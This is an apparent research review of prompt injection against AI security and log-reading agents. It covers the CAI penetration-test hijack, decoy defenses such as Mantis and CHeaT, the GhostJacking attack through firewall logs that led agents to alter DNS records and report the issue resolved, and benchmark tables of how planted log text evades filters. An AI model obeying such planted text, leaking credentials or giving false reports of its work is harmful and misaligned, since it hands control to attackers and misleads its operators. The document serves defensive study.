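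InjectDefuser, the defense they propose, has three parts:

1. The prompt marks the page's HTML as untrusted, using boundary markers with random identifiers that an attacker can't predict. It splits the URL into labeled parts and warns the model to reject common excuses such as research or education.
2. A small model identifies the brand from the page's title and metadata. The software then looks up that brand's legitimate domains and adds them to the prompt.
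3. The software checks that the reply has the required format, corrects small errors and flags serious ones as possible attacks.

With GPT-5, InjectDefuser reduced successful attacks to five in 2,000, all of them malformed replies. This is a strong result, but the test favored the defense because the warning named several of the excuses used in the attacks and the database contained the tested brands. The test did not include attackers who adapt to the defense. The brand lookup also relies on text the attacker wrote, so a misleading title could make the software look up the wrong brand or none.

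InjectDefuser added about three seconds per site with GPT-5 and cost less than a tenth of a cent in extra input. It is much less useful for weaker models because of its remaining failure rates, and Koide and colleagues consider it practical mainly for stronger ones. ClaimMirage gives another reason for caution. It did not test InjectDefuser as a whole, but labeled parts and official domains did not reliably protect the models it tested.

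When Koide and colleagues searched real phishing sites for planted text aimed at language models, they found no clear examples.

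## Can a server take over the security agent that scans it?

Researchers have shown in controlled tests that a hostile server can take over a penetration-testing agent. In the best-documented case, however, the planted text was in a web page and the HTTP headers were ordinary. Defenders also use this channel, planting text on their own servers to mislead hostile AI agents. Newer models often resist crude planted instructions, but plausible false evidence still misleads many of them.

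### Why these agents are exposed

Penetration-testing agents can use a command line, and they read text from the server they are testing. That server is more likely than most to be hostile. Companies usually commission these tests on their own systems, but an intruder may already control one of those systems, and investigators also send agents to servers they suspect.

*Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Rahul Dev T Y and Nath, 2026) argues that existing safeguards suit chatbots better than penetration-testing agents. The safeguards assume that a person is supervising, the exchange is short, the input comes from trusted channels and the model produces only text. Penetration-testing agents often break all four assumptions, for example by turning the model's output directly into commands. The paper bases its argument on an analysis of how the agents are built, not on live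 attacks. Some designs are less exposed. PentestGPT, an early tool, originally only suggested commands for a person to run.

Penetration testing also makes hostile text harder to recognize. A command in the middle of a news article is suspicious to an agent summarizing the article, but to a penetration-testing agent, a stray command or password is a possible finding, and the obvious next step may be to try it. An attacker can therefore present an instruction as evidence of the weakness the agent was sent to find.

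### The Cybersecurity AI study

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested a framework of the same name, CAI for short, which connects a language model to security tools and a command line. Rynning discovered the weakness and reported it. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, the company that makes CAI, so the company was partly testing its own product. The worked example in the paper, published in August 2025, goes as follows:

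1. The agent asked a test server for its headers alone. They were the standard headers of a simple web server, and the agent concluded that the service was legitimate and worth a closer look.
2. The agent fetched the page, which contained hostile text presented as a security finding. CAI labeled the reply as data before passing it to the model.
3. The agent reported that it had found a vulnerability and worked out what a disguised command in the text would do. The command would have given the server's operator remote control of the tester's machine.
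4. The agent prepared to run the command, and the researchers stopped it.

The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning believe that the ordinary headers helped establish trust and that the data label made the text seem more credible, but they report no comparison runs to confirm either effect.

The agent had asked to see the headers, so hostile text in a header would have reached the model one step earlier, but the study didn't test this. The study is good evidence that a server's reply can lead an agent to the point of running an attacker's code, but only indirect evidence about headers.

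In another variant, the attack succeeded completely, and the agent sent the test server the environment variables from its own machine. These are settings that often include passwords and keys, and here they included an API key, a credential that lets software use a paid service.

The researchers tried 14 attack variants ten times each. Of the 140 attempts, 128 (91.4%) succeeded. The least successful category worked in 70% of attempts and the most successful in all of them. The paper also gives a success rate of 100%, which means only that every variant worked at least once.

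The 91.4% figure is not a reliable guide to current agents. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning don't name the model they used, and newer models have replaced those available in August 2025. The researchers also call the agent unprotected but write that earlier safeguards were active, so it is unclear how much protection it had.

### CAI's four layers of defense

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning then added defenses at four points:

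- **The machine.** CAI can run its commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that makes it harder for a successful attack to reach the tester's own computer.
- **The reply.** The command-line tool checks fetched web content for known attack patterns. If it finds one, it returns an error. It labels all other external content as data.
- **Files.** CAI refuses to write scripts that contain certain disguised commands, because an agent that can't run a command directly might save it to a file and run the file.
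- **The model's input and output.** Pattern matching and a separate AI check examine what goes in. Another filter blocks outgoing web requests that would carry information from the tester's machine.

With these defenses in place, none of the 140 attempts succeeded, and the average delay was about 12 milliseconds. But these were the same attacks that had exposed the weakness, and some of the filters look for patterns found in them. If each of the 14 variants counts once, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 19%, even for new attacks of a similar kind. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning themselves call the protection fragile, because any new model capability could open a way around it.

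They also claim that the defenses would wrongly block fewer than one harmless reply in 1,000 (a false-positive rate below 0.1%), but they report no test that supports this. To establish it with 95% confidence, they would need to test about 3,000 harmless replies with no false alarms. The rate matters because a penetration tester's legitimate material is full of suspicious commands, and a filter that removed them would hide real findings.

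Other researchers later found that CAI could still be misled. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) ran CAI with two DeepSeek V4 models against a decoy that asked for an API key, presenting the key as a value the agent needed for its attack. CAI sent its key in five of six runs, although it instructs its model to inspect replies for malicious content. Wang and colleagues assumed an agent without a sandbox, so they did not test all four layers together.

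### Scanners that test a company's own website

In the CAI study, the attacker ran the server. *AI-powered scanner vulnerabilities*, training material from the web security toolmaker PortSwigger, instead describes a company that uses an AI-powered scanner on its own website, where an outsider has left instructions in a comment or product review.

PortSwigger identifies three kinds of access that make such a scanner valuable to an attacker:

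- It often runs inside the company's network, where it can reach services that are closed to the public.
- It often has credentials and logged-in sessions, sometimes with an administrator's permissions. Planted text could lead it to delete users or change account settings.
- It can post text where outsiders can read it. A scanner normally fills in forms as part of its tests, so it could copy a secret from an internal page into a public comment.

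The scanner is already inside the network, so the attacker doesn't have to get in. PortSwigger compares this to cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a website makes a visitor's browser send a request with the visitor's permissions.

A hijacked scanner can also do damage through the request headers it sends. Many web systems use the Host header, which names the site a visitor wants, to decide which internal server should answer. PortSwigger warns that text planted in a comment could get a scanner to change this header and so reach a server that outsiders can't.

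A site's operator controls its response headers, so prompt injections in headers mainly threaten agents that visit servers run by strangers. For a company scanning its own site, comments, reviews and profile fields are a greater risk.

Like David C, PortSwigger advises developers to assume that an attacker can control the agent. The scanner should have only the permissions the current test requires, and a dedicated test account instead of an administrator's. The application should enforce access rules, because the model may not refuse a harmful request. PortSwigger offers this as a threat model and gives no figures for how often such attacks succeed.

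### Mantis

A defender can exploit the same weakness when the agent belongs to an intruder. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that places decoy services beside a company's real ones, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins and a web login page with an obvious flaw. Mantis treats any visitor that exploits a decoy as hostile, and only then plants instructions in the decoy's reply. The instructions are hidden from people who view the reply in an ordinary browser or terminal.

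The instructions serve one of two purposes. The counterstrike is meant to make the agent give the defender remote control of the attacker's machine. The tarpit sends the agent into an endless tree of fake folders, which wastes its time and increases the attacker's bill for the model.

Mantis can also use network metadata to suggest that a decoy service has a particular flaw. It does this by adding a hidden hint to the decoy's Server header, which normally names the web server's software. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that this may not count as prompt injection, because the hint makes a claim rather than giving an instruction. Their main results don't show how much the hint contributed.

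The researchers tested Mantis against three agents, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three practice machines that were very easy to break into. Easy machines make the defense harder, since an agent that quickly finds a real weakness has less time to fall for a decoy. Mantis succeeded in about 95% of runs. These results are now mainly of historical interest because both models are more than two years old.

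### Deterring intruders without giving orders

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents a broader approach, a tool called CHeaT that plants text to hide valuable systems, reveal an AI intruder's presence, or make the intruder stop or waste time. Only one of its 15 techniques requires prompt injection. Most of the others use false information, such as a wrong software version or a trail of worthless leads. Another is designed to trigger the model's safety refusals, as are some of the rare website headers meant to turn agents away.

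The researchers planted text in 17 kinds of places, including file names, web pages, port scan results and the banner of a remote-login service. The login banner ranked 15th in effectiveness, but they found that location generally made little difference. If so, metadata could work about as well as file contents for a defender.

On average, the techniques worked in 55% to 68% of cases, depending on the model. But for false information, the researchers counted a success whenever the claim entered the agent's notes, even if the attack could have continued. A full test on 11 practice machines is more informative. PentestGPT with GPT-4o got into seven of them at least once in three tries when there was no planted text, and into none when each machine had ten pieces of it.

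Wording the text as a prompt injection usually made it less effective, because the models detected the manipulation. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues therefore doubt that injection will be a reliable defense in the long run and expect false information to remain effective longer.

The study also tested attackers who knew about the defense. A strong warning in the agent's instructions cut the traps' success rate to about 1%, but the agent also rejected at least 94% of harmless material. A more balanced attacking agent, which combined several detectors, rejected 25% of harmless material and fell for 14.2% of traps. If each trap worked independently, an agent that met ten would have about a 78% chance of falling for at least one (1 − 0.858^10 ≈ 0.78). Traps on one system probably aren't independent, since an agent that recognizes one may become more suspicious of the rest.

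### Results with newer attackers

None of the more recent systems exactly repeats the Mantis or CHeaT experiments, but several test similar ideas on newer models.

*AgentTrap*, the system that obtained CAI's API key, adjusts its decoy's replies to what the agent does. Wang and colleagues tested it on eight publicly available agents. It captured keys in 9 of 48 runs, all from CAI and one other agent. The three agents that used Claude models recognized the request as an attempt to steal a credential and refused. Another agent, Strix, kept its key where its attack tools couldn't reach it, so the key would have been safe even if the model had agreed to hand it over.

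*AgentSnare* (2026) uses decoys to draw an attacking agent toward a fake server. It reports no successful attacks on the real targets in any of 60 combinations of model and vulnerability, with attackers that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. About 90% of the agents' attempts to complete their task relied on evidence from the decoy.

The defense in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) relies less on the attacker continuing to believe in a decoy. When a visitor uses a planted password, opens a fake page or attacks a part of the site that the defender has marked as risky, the software sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the website. The attackers in the tests included ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026.

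The table compares how often attackers reached the real target.

| Defense | Attacker | Without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis, by Pasquini and colleagues | Three agents with 2024 models | 134 of 150 runs | 11 of 450 runs |
| CHeaT, by Ayzenshteyn and colleagues | PentestGPT with GPT-4o | 7 of 11 machines | 0 of 11 machines |
| AgentTrap, by Wang and colleagues | Eight agents with 2026 models | 46 of 48 runs | 38 of 48 runs |
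| Isolated copy, by Roh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 tasks | 5 of 40 tasks |
| Isolated copy, by Roh and colleagues | ARTEX | 20 of 40 tasks | 0 of 40 tasks (31 valid runs) |
| Isolated copy, by Roh and colleagues | ARTEX, on new tasks | 15 of 20 tasks | 0 of 20 tasks |

The targets and rules differed, so the rows can't be used to rank the defenses. But AgentTrap's small effect shows that a decoy can fool an agent without protecting the real system, because the agent may attack both.

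Moving the attacker to a copy of the site avoids this problem. In about half of the defended runs, ARTEX's attack worked on the copy while the real site remained intact. Roh and colleagues point out that the remaining danger is requests that reach the real site before the software identifies the attacker. An attacker could also change its apparent identity and start again as a new visitor. The results for Opus 4.8 are the least independent because the researchers had developed the defense on those tasks.

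ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 defended tasks, although it had been instructed to be skeptical of convenient shortcuts. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, also concludes that deception still works on AI attackers, but for different reasons than on people. It draws on a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton that compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human security testers.

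### Harm to authorized testers

Defensive text can also affect people who have permission to test a system. Mantis treats exploiting a decoy as proof of hostile intent, but an authorized tester would exploit it too. A counterstrike could then give the defender control of the tester's machine, and a key-stealing decoy could capture the tester's credentials. The tools in Wang and colleagues' experiment are publicly available, so both legitimate testers and criminals can use them.

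A company can exempt a tester it has hired by listing the tester's network address. This is harder with a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to report flaws, because the company may not know in advance who they are. Text in a banner or header may also be collected by monitoring agents and internet-wide scanners that aren't attacking anything. A false hint that a server is vulnerable could end up in a scan database and mislead people uninvolved in any attack.

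None of these experiments measures how often authorized testers would be harmed. Wang and colleagues reduce the risk to ordinary users by placing decoys at addresses the normal website never uses, and they plan to measure interference with legitimate users in future work.

### Legal doubt

The counterstrike is a form of hacking back, in which the victim of an attack breaks into the attacker's computer. Computer crime laws generally forbid entering another person's machine without permission, and a company can't safely assume that being attacked first is a legal defense. The attacking machine may also belong to an innocent third party, since intruders often work through hijacked computers.

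Pasquini and colleagues acknowledged the legal and ethical problems and confined their experiments to isolated systems. Two of them, Pasquini and Ateniese, later co-wrote *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), which describes Mantis's active mode as not generally applicable because it can be considered hack-back. Decoys that only waste an intruder's time, or an isolated copy on the defender's own servers, raise fewer legal problems because they don't require access to anyone else's machine.

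### Will these defenses keep working?

A defense that relies on prompt injection becomes weaker as models learn to resist it. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), fixed injections had stopped working on frontier models by mid-2025, though attacks that adapt to the model still succeed. A defender who plants one line of text and never changes it is using a fixed injection. Better resistance protects both authorized testers from hostile servers and intruders from defensive injections.

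False evidence may stay effective longer because an intruder has to trust some of what it finds to make progress. But attackers can also learn to recognize decoys. In one test that *Say Shibboleth* cites, an agent correctly identified honeypots (decoy systems) in 97% of cases when its instructions described their typical signs, and in 19% when they didn't.

Pasquini and colleagues designed the traps in *Say Shibboleth* to work without injection. Before it releases fake credentials, a decoy service requests information that a real service might require, such as a written reason for a change. The researchers used the agent's answers to identify which of 15 models was behind an attack, and they were right about 90% of the time. Agents told to hide their identity gave false names, but their writing still helped to identify the model. These traps give a defender information about an intruder's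 tools but do not by themselves stop the attack.

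## Can a blocked request steer the agent that reads the logs?

A blocked request can steer the agent that reads the logs under some conditions. In August 2026, researchers showed that text in a blocked web request could lead an AI agent to redirect a company's website and email to an attacker. The firewall stopped the request as intended but copied its text into a log. An agent with permission to change the company's settings later read that log.

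The success rate of such attacks depends heavily on the test. Planted text misled Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 90% of attempts in one setup, but the model was never observed running a planted command in 160 trials of another.

### How the text outlives the request

A firewall can log a visitor's User-Agent even when it blocks the request. Security staff need that record to study attacks and to notice when the firewall blocks a customer by mistake.

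The agent that reads the log can have far more authority than the visitor who wrote the text. The visitor can only send requests to the public website, but an agent that helps security staff may be able to change firewall rules, DNS settings or cloud accounts. In IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), the security adviser Jeff Brown says that once an agent can both read a security log and change live systems, "every field an outsider can write to becomes a command line".

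Pandey and Bhujang point out that logs suit an attacker better than web pages. Someone who plants text on a page has to hope the right agent will visit it, whereas a company's logging system collects the attacker's requests automatically. A single request can also contain both a real attack and the text meant to explain it away. Being blocked may even help the attacker, since blocked requests are among the events staff ask agents to review.

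Security companies already use AI agents to analyze security alerts. Cloudflare (2026), which filters and relays traffic for many websites, describes a service in which ordinary software collects the evidence about an alert, AI agents interpret it, and human analysts receive the recommendations. Planted text could still distort a recommendation, but a person would have to accept that recommendation before anything changed.

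### From a log entry to changed DNS settings

Tenet Security, an Israeli startup that sells protection against rogue agents, presented the August attack at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, and named it GhostJacking. The demonstration combined Cloudflare's firewall with the agent in the code editor Cursor. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* and SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describe the sequence:

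1. The attacker sent a request with planted text in its User-Agent header. The text resembled a finding from a security scanner.
2. Cloudflare's firewall blocked the request and logged the text word for word.
3. A user asked the agent to review the blocked events.
4. The agent read the entry and treated the false finding as a real fault in the company's DNS settings.
5. The agent "repaired" the fault by changing one DNS record and adding another, which let the attacker receive the company's web and email traffic. It then reported that it had resolved the problem.

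The attack required the agent to read Cloudflare's records through one connector and change the company's Cloudflare settings through another. With only the first connector, the agent could have given the user a false report but could not have changed the DNS settings.

Ordinary security software does not recognize anything in this sequence as a break-in, because the agent used access that the company had given it. Antipov reports that, according to Tenet, endpoint protection, firewalls and access controls all failed to detect the agent's actions. Brown expects that if the agent works under an employee's credentials, investigators may also be unable to show whether the employee or the agent made the change.

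The 90% figure comes from tests on a different agent, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. SecurityWeek quotes Tenet as saying that the attack worked "9 times out of 10" and that the firewall had blocked every request. The press accounts don't give the number of trials, so it's hard to tell how precise the figure is. Nine successes in ten trials would be compatible with a true success rate from about 55% to nearly 100%, and 90 in 100 with a rate from about 82% to 95%. Either result would mean that the attack usually works in that setup.

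Tenet also has a commercial interest in the result. It argues that sandboxes and better prompts are not enough and that companies need software that watches an agent and stops it before it acts, which is close to what Tenet sells. It has released a free tool that restricts what Cursor and Claude Code can do. Tenet's commercial interest doesn't make the demonstration wrong, but the press accounts include no replication by an outside team.

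### The Datadog and Sentry attacks

Tenet attacked users of two other services, Datadog and Sentry, with false error reports. These reports are not network metadata, but they reach an agent in much the same way. Datadog monitors companies' software and servers, and Sentry collects reports of software errors. Both accept reports from code that runs in visitors' browsers, so the keys for submitting them are often visible in a website's public code.

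In the Datadog attack, an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors. The agent read a false alert, ran the command that the alert recommended, and exposed passwords and cloud credentials to the attacker.

The Sentry attack passed through two agents. Sentry's agent, Seer, read a false error report and repeated the attacker's proposed fix as its own conclusion. Cursor received that conclusion and ran the attacker's code. A label on the original report would not have protected Cursor unless Seer had copied it into its answer, because the attacker's text looked like the work of a trusted service when it reached Cursor.

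Tenet had already published an attack through Sentry, called Agentjacking, in June. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports that more than 100 agents acted on planted errors in controlled tests. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* adds that the agents belonged to more than 100 companies, including a Fortune 100 technology firm. The evidence for the Sentry attack is therefore broader than the evidence for the Cloudflare attack, since the press accounts of the latter describe only Tenet's own tests.

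### What the vendors did

Tenet reported the attacks to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*. SC Media quotes Tenet as saying that the companies fixed what they could before the talk. Tenet calls the underlying weakness "a design reality" that the platforms acknowledge they cannot remove from their side. The coverage of the talk includes no statement from Cloudflare or Datadog, so this is only Tenet's account of their position.

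Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34*, reports that Sentry learned of the attack on 3 June and had added a filter for one particular string by 12 June. Sentry declined to make a broader change, which it called "technically not defensible". A filter for one string stops the attack that Tenet submitted but not the same request in other words. (Callahan writes for Forkast, a news site that calls its writers "minds", which suggests that they may be AI systems.)

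Sentry has some reason to be reluctant. An error report is useful because it records what went wrong, including text a user typed, and Sentry can't know what each customer's agent will do with that text. The same is true of firewall logs. If Cloudflare deleted every User-Agent that contained a sentence, analysts would lose evidence about attackers, and an attacker could move the text to another logged field.

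Tenet also found a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Desktop application that let an attacker use text planted in a document to send data past the application's network restrictions. Anthropic fixed this ordinary software bug before the talk. In the Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry attacks, by contrast, each product worked as its makers intended.

### How many companies are exposed?

Published figures for the number of exposed organizations differ by a factor of more than 300. *The Architecture of Failure* (Hayes, 2026), a Forkast article dated the day before the talk, gave an estimate of more than 15,000. After the talk, SC Media reported that Tenet had found at least 48 organizations with a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare setup.

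Antipov's account reconciles the figures. Tenet found 73 public documents connected with 48 companies and extrapolated from those to more than 15,000. The larger number is an estimate of how common the setup might be, and Antipov notes that it isn't a count of confirmed break-ins.

Several other numbers appear in the coverage and are easy to confuse with these.

| Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
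|---|---|---|
| 48 organizations, including 6 in the Fortune 500 | Potentially vulnerable Cloudflare setups that Tenet found | SC Media |
| More than 15,000 organizations | An extrapolation from documents connected with 48 companies | Hayes, Antipov |
| 27% of the Fortune 1000 | An estimate of exposure through Cloudflare, with no method given | Hayes |
| Half of the Fortune 500 | Apparently, the share of companies that use the affected platforms | Infosecurity Magazine |
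| More than 2,700 | Datadog keys visible to the public | SC Media |
| Nearly 2,400 | Sentry identifiers visible to the public | SC Media |

Infosecurity Magazine's opening claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable is the least reliable. The article's only support is that 42% of them use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. A company that uses Cloudflare is exposed only if it has an agent that can read the firewall's logs and change its settings, and someone asks that agent to look at the blocked events. Antipov says 2,700 organizations have a vulnerable Cloudflare setup, but SC Media, SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine all use that figure for the Datadog keys, so Antipov has probably mixed up the two.

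The best-supported count for Cloudflare is 48 companies, which Tenet found because they had left public traces of their setup. Most companies don't advertise which tools their agents can use, so the true total could be far higher, but a sample of companies that leave such traces is a weak basis for estimating it.

### Wrong verdicts without any tools

An agent that misreports an attack can help the attacker stay unnoticed, even if it changes nothing. Pandey and Bhujang measured how often planted log text could make a model do this. They modeled synthetic log entries on two public datasets of network attacks. Each test used 200 entries, 120 of which recorded attacks, such as attempts to break into a database or guess a password.

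Each malicious entry had planted text added to one randomly chosen field. The possible fields included the User-Agent, the requested web address, the content sent with the request, the name in a DNS query, and the username in a failed login. The paper doesn't break down the results by field, so it can't show whether planted text is more dangerous in a User-Agent than in a DNS query.

The planted text came in four kinds:

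- a direct order to disregard earlier instructions
- a false claim to come from security staff
- text that imitated the structure of the log or a finished verdict
- an order made to look like encoded data

The model was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It either classified an entry, summarized it or recommended a response. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model labeled a malicious entry benign, omitted or played down the attack in its summary, or recommended no action.

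They compared a prompt with no defense to three defended versions. In the first, the software labeled each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The other two kept those labels, and one added a keyword filter for suspicious text while the other added a fixed set of permitted answers. Text that resembled encoded data failed every time, and the table leaves it out.

| Planted text | Task | No defense | Labels | Labels and filter | Labels and fixed answers |
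|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | Classify | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct order | Summarize | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Direct order | Recommend | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| False authority | Classify | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| False authority | Summarize | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| False authority | Recommend | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Imitated structure | Classify | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Imitated structure | Summarize | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
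| Imitated structure | Recommend | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Direct orders never changed a classification, which fits OpenAI's report that newer models resist bare commands, but they did have some effect on the other tasks. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst based on earlier research into prompt injection. The simulation predicted that direct orders would succeed in 92% of undefended classifications, but none succeeded against the real model. A company that tests its agent only with direct orders could therefore conclude that the agent is much safer than it is.

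The paper reports no test of the same malicious entries without planted text, but the planted text that resembled encoded data serves as a rough substitute. GPT-4o mini never missed an attack with that text in any task, so it could evidently recognize these attacks when the added text had no effect. The high success rates are therefore better evidence of manipulation than the scores in garak's WHOIS test, which had no comparable check.

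Summaries were the easiest output to distort. A model that classifies an entry can only get the label wrong, whereas a summary can mislead by leaving something out or describing it too mildly. When text that imitated the log's structure succeeded against the undefended summarizer, the researchers almost never counted an explicit benign label, so a monitor that looked only for such labels would have missed nearly all of those failures. The scoring is not entirely clear, however, because the paper's example of a successful attack on a summary includes a statement that the entry had been classified as benign.

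### What the defenses achieved

Across all the kinds of text and tasks, the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defense to 17.3% with labels, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with fixed answers. These averages understate the problem because half of the attacks hardly ever worked. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the average fell from about 50% with no defense to about 24% with fixed answers. An attacker who knew which kinds of text worked would succeed at these higher rates.

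Labeling the fields and restricting the answers worked best on average, but it did worse than labeling alone against false claims of authority, which changed 33% of classifications instead of 15%. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a forced choice between two options pushes doubtful cases toward "benign". Their list of permitted answers also included "suspicious", so this explanation is incomplete.

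Restricting the answer keeps planted words out of the model's report but doesn't prevent the model from choosing the wrong answer. Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring the model to cite the specific fields that support a benign verdict and having a person review serious cases. A citation would help a reviewer notice that the only evidence for "benign" was a User-Agent in which the visitor claimed to be on the security team.

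These results come from one small, old model reading artificial logs, and the percentages may be quite different for a current model. Real logs also cut off long fields and reformat text, which could weaken an attack or make it harder to recognize. The overall pattern is more informative than the individual numbers. Appeals to plausible authority worked better than blunt orders, and summaries were more vulnerable than labels.

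### Agents that run the repair they read about

An agent with command-line access can act on text planted in logs as well as repeat it. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models as assistants that investigate faults in cloud systems. Shah planted text mostly in application errors, build output and records of cloud activity. Such logs often quote what a user typed before a program failed, so an outsider may be able to plant text in them without special access.

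The benchmark has 32 planted texts and 10 harmless logs for comparison. Some of the planted texts use obvious override language, but others resemble the repair instructions engineers write for one another. Shah ran each planted text five times on every model, or 160 trials per model, and repeated this under three different instructions. The test software gave the model three tools for reading and two for running commands. It intercepted every command, so none could do damage, and ended the trial at the first command it classed as dangerous.

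The table shows two of the three instructions. The "may fix" prompt allowed the model to run commands to investigate and fix problems. The report-only prompt instructed it to investigate and report without making repairs. The first and last results columns count only trials in which the model's first dangerous command was an exact copy of the planted one.

| Model | Ran the planted command, may fix | Ran any dangerous command, may fix | Ran a dangerous command on a harmless log, may fix | Ran the planted command, report only |
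|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Disguising the planted instructions worked better than wording them forcefully. GPT-4o resisted one obvious text in all five trials but obeyed a disguised one in all five. Devstral's output said it was running a command because the logs documented it as the solution. In six of the 32 texts, the planted command would have run the attacker's code. Six of the eight models ran at least some of those commands, while the two Claude models ran none under any of the three instructions.

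The harmless logs provide a baseline for the second column of results. Llama ran dangerous commands on 44% of them, so it is risky even without an attacker. Kimi ran no dangerous commands on harmless logs but ran them in 42.5% of trials with planted text, so the text probably influenced it far more often than its 11.9% rate of exact copying suggests. Opus 4.6 was about as likely to run a dangerous command on a harmless log as on one with planted text. The comparison is rough because there were only ten harmless logs, and some recorded repairs that engineers had already finished, to test whether a model would repeat them.

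Models that recognized an attack did not always leave the system alone. Sonnet 4.6 pointed out the planted text in 115 of 160 trials, yet ran a dangerous command of its own in 31. In one trial, Gemini removed a suspicious address from a planted command and ran the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

### Why a report-only instruction helped

Telling the models, in two short sentences, to report without making repairs reduced the rate of exact copying to below 2% for every model except Llama. It also eliminated dangerous commands on the harmless logs. The effect was large because the planted texts looked like repair instructions, and once the user had ruled out repairs, the model no longer had to decide whether a particular repair was genuine.

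An agent told to make no repairs has an easier task than one warned about untrusted text, because the warned agent can still make repairs and has to recognize the bad ones. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that such a warning failed in Tenet's attack through Sentry, where agents ran the attacker's code even when told to ignore it. That failure doesn't show that a ban on repairs would fail too.

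The report-only instruction works only if the model follows it, and Llama still ran the planted command in 30% of trials. It also doesn't help someone who wants the agent to fix the fault. IANS recommends removing the ability to make changes from any agent that reads logs, a safeguard that doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

### Cloud filters missed the planted text

Shah also ran the logs through commercial and open-source prompt injection filters. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield detected one of the 32 planted texts, the one with the most obvious override language. Google's Model Armor detected none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI detected one and wrongly flagged a harmless log. Amazon's filter did not inspect tool output, so Shah gave it no score.

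According to Shah, the filters did recognize the same texts without the surrounding log. Shah's explanation is that the filters learned to detect blunt attempts to override instructions, while time stamps, error codes and service names make a planted command look like normal technical material. The paper doesn't report detection rates for the texts on their own, so the size of this effect is unknown.

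A filter that caught one of only 32 texts could have a true detection rate of up to about 16% for texts of this kind, which would still be too low to rely on. Google told Shah that its reward program for security reports does not cover ways around the safety filters in its AI products. Shah also reported the finding to Microsoft.

Checking the commands that a model proposed worked better, though Shah describes it as only partly successful and gives no detection rates. A command that grants new access rights is recognizable whatever text led the model to propose it. A change to a DNS record is less distinctive because administrators make such changes routinely.

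### Why Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% in one test and about 90% in another

The gap must come from the setup, because chance can't account for it. If Sonnet 4.6 had obeyed planted text 90% of the time in LogJack, the probability of no successes in 160 trials would have been practically zero.

| | LogJack | GhostJacking |
|---|---|---|
| Result for Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 160 trials | About 90%, number of trials not reported |
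| Agent | A test program with five tools | Claude Code connected to Cloudflare |
| Location of the text | Application errors and other cloud logs | The User-Agent in a firewall log |
| Planted text | 32 different texts | A false finding from a security scanner |
| Harmful action | Commands such as granting access or running code | A change to DNS settings |
| Counted as a success | The first dangerous command copied the planted one | Apparently, the agent changed the DNS settings |

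The most important difference is probably the choice of text. LogJack's figure is an average over 32 texts that Shah wrote and then used on every model. GhostJacking's figure appears to describe repeated use of one attack that Tenet had already found to work. A model can resist all 32 of Shah's texts and still obey a different one almost every time, and an attacker needs only one that works. If each LogJack text is counted once, zero successes in 32 is compatible with a success rate of up to about 11% for new texts of the same kind.

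Tenet may also have adapted its wording to the model. SecurityWeek reports that in a laboratory test, Tenet had one AI session attack another and revise its text after each refusal until the target accepted it. SecurityWeek doesn't say whether Tenet developed the text for the Cloudflare attack this way. If so, the 90% would reflect what a persistent attacker can achieve, which LogJack did not try to measure.

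The definition of success also makes LogJack's 0% look safer than it is. A paraphrased or partly cleaned-up version of the planted command would not have counted. In the 31 trials in which Sonnet ran a dangerous command of its own, the software stopped the test at once, so the results don't show whether Sonnet would have run the planted command next. Even if it had in all 31, its rate would have been 19.4%, so the early stopping can explain only a small part of the difference.

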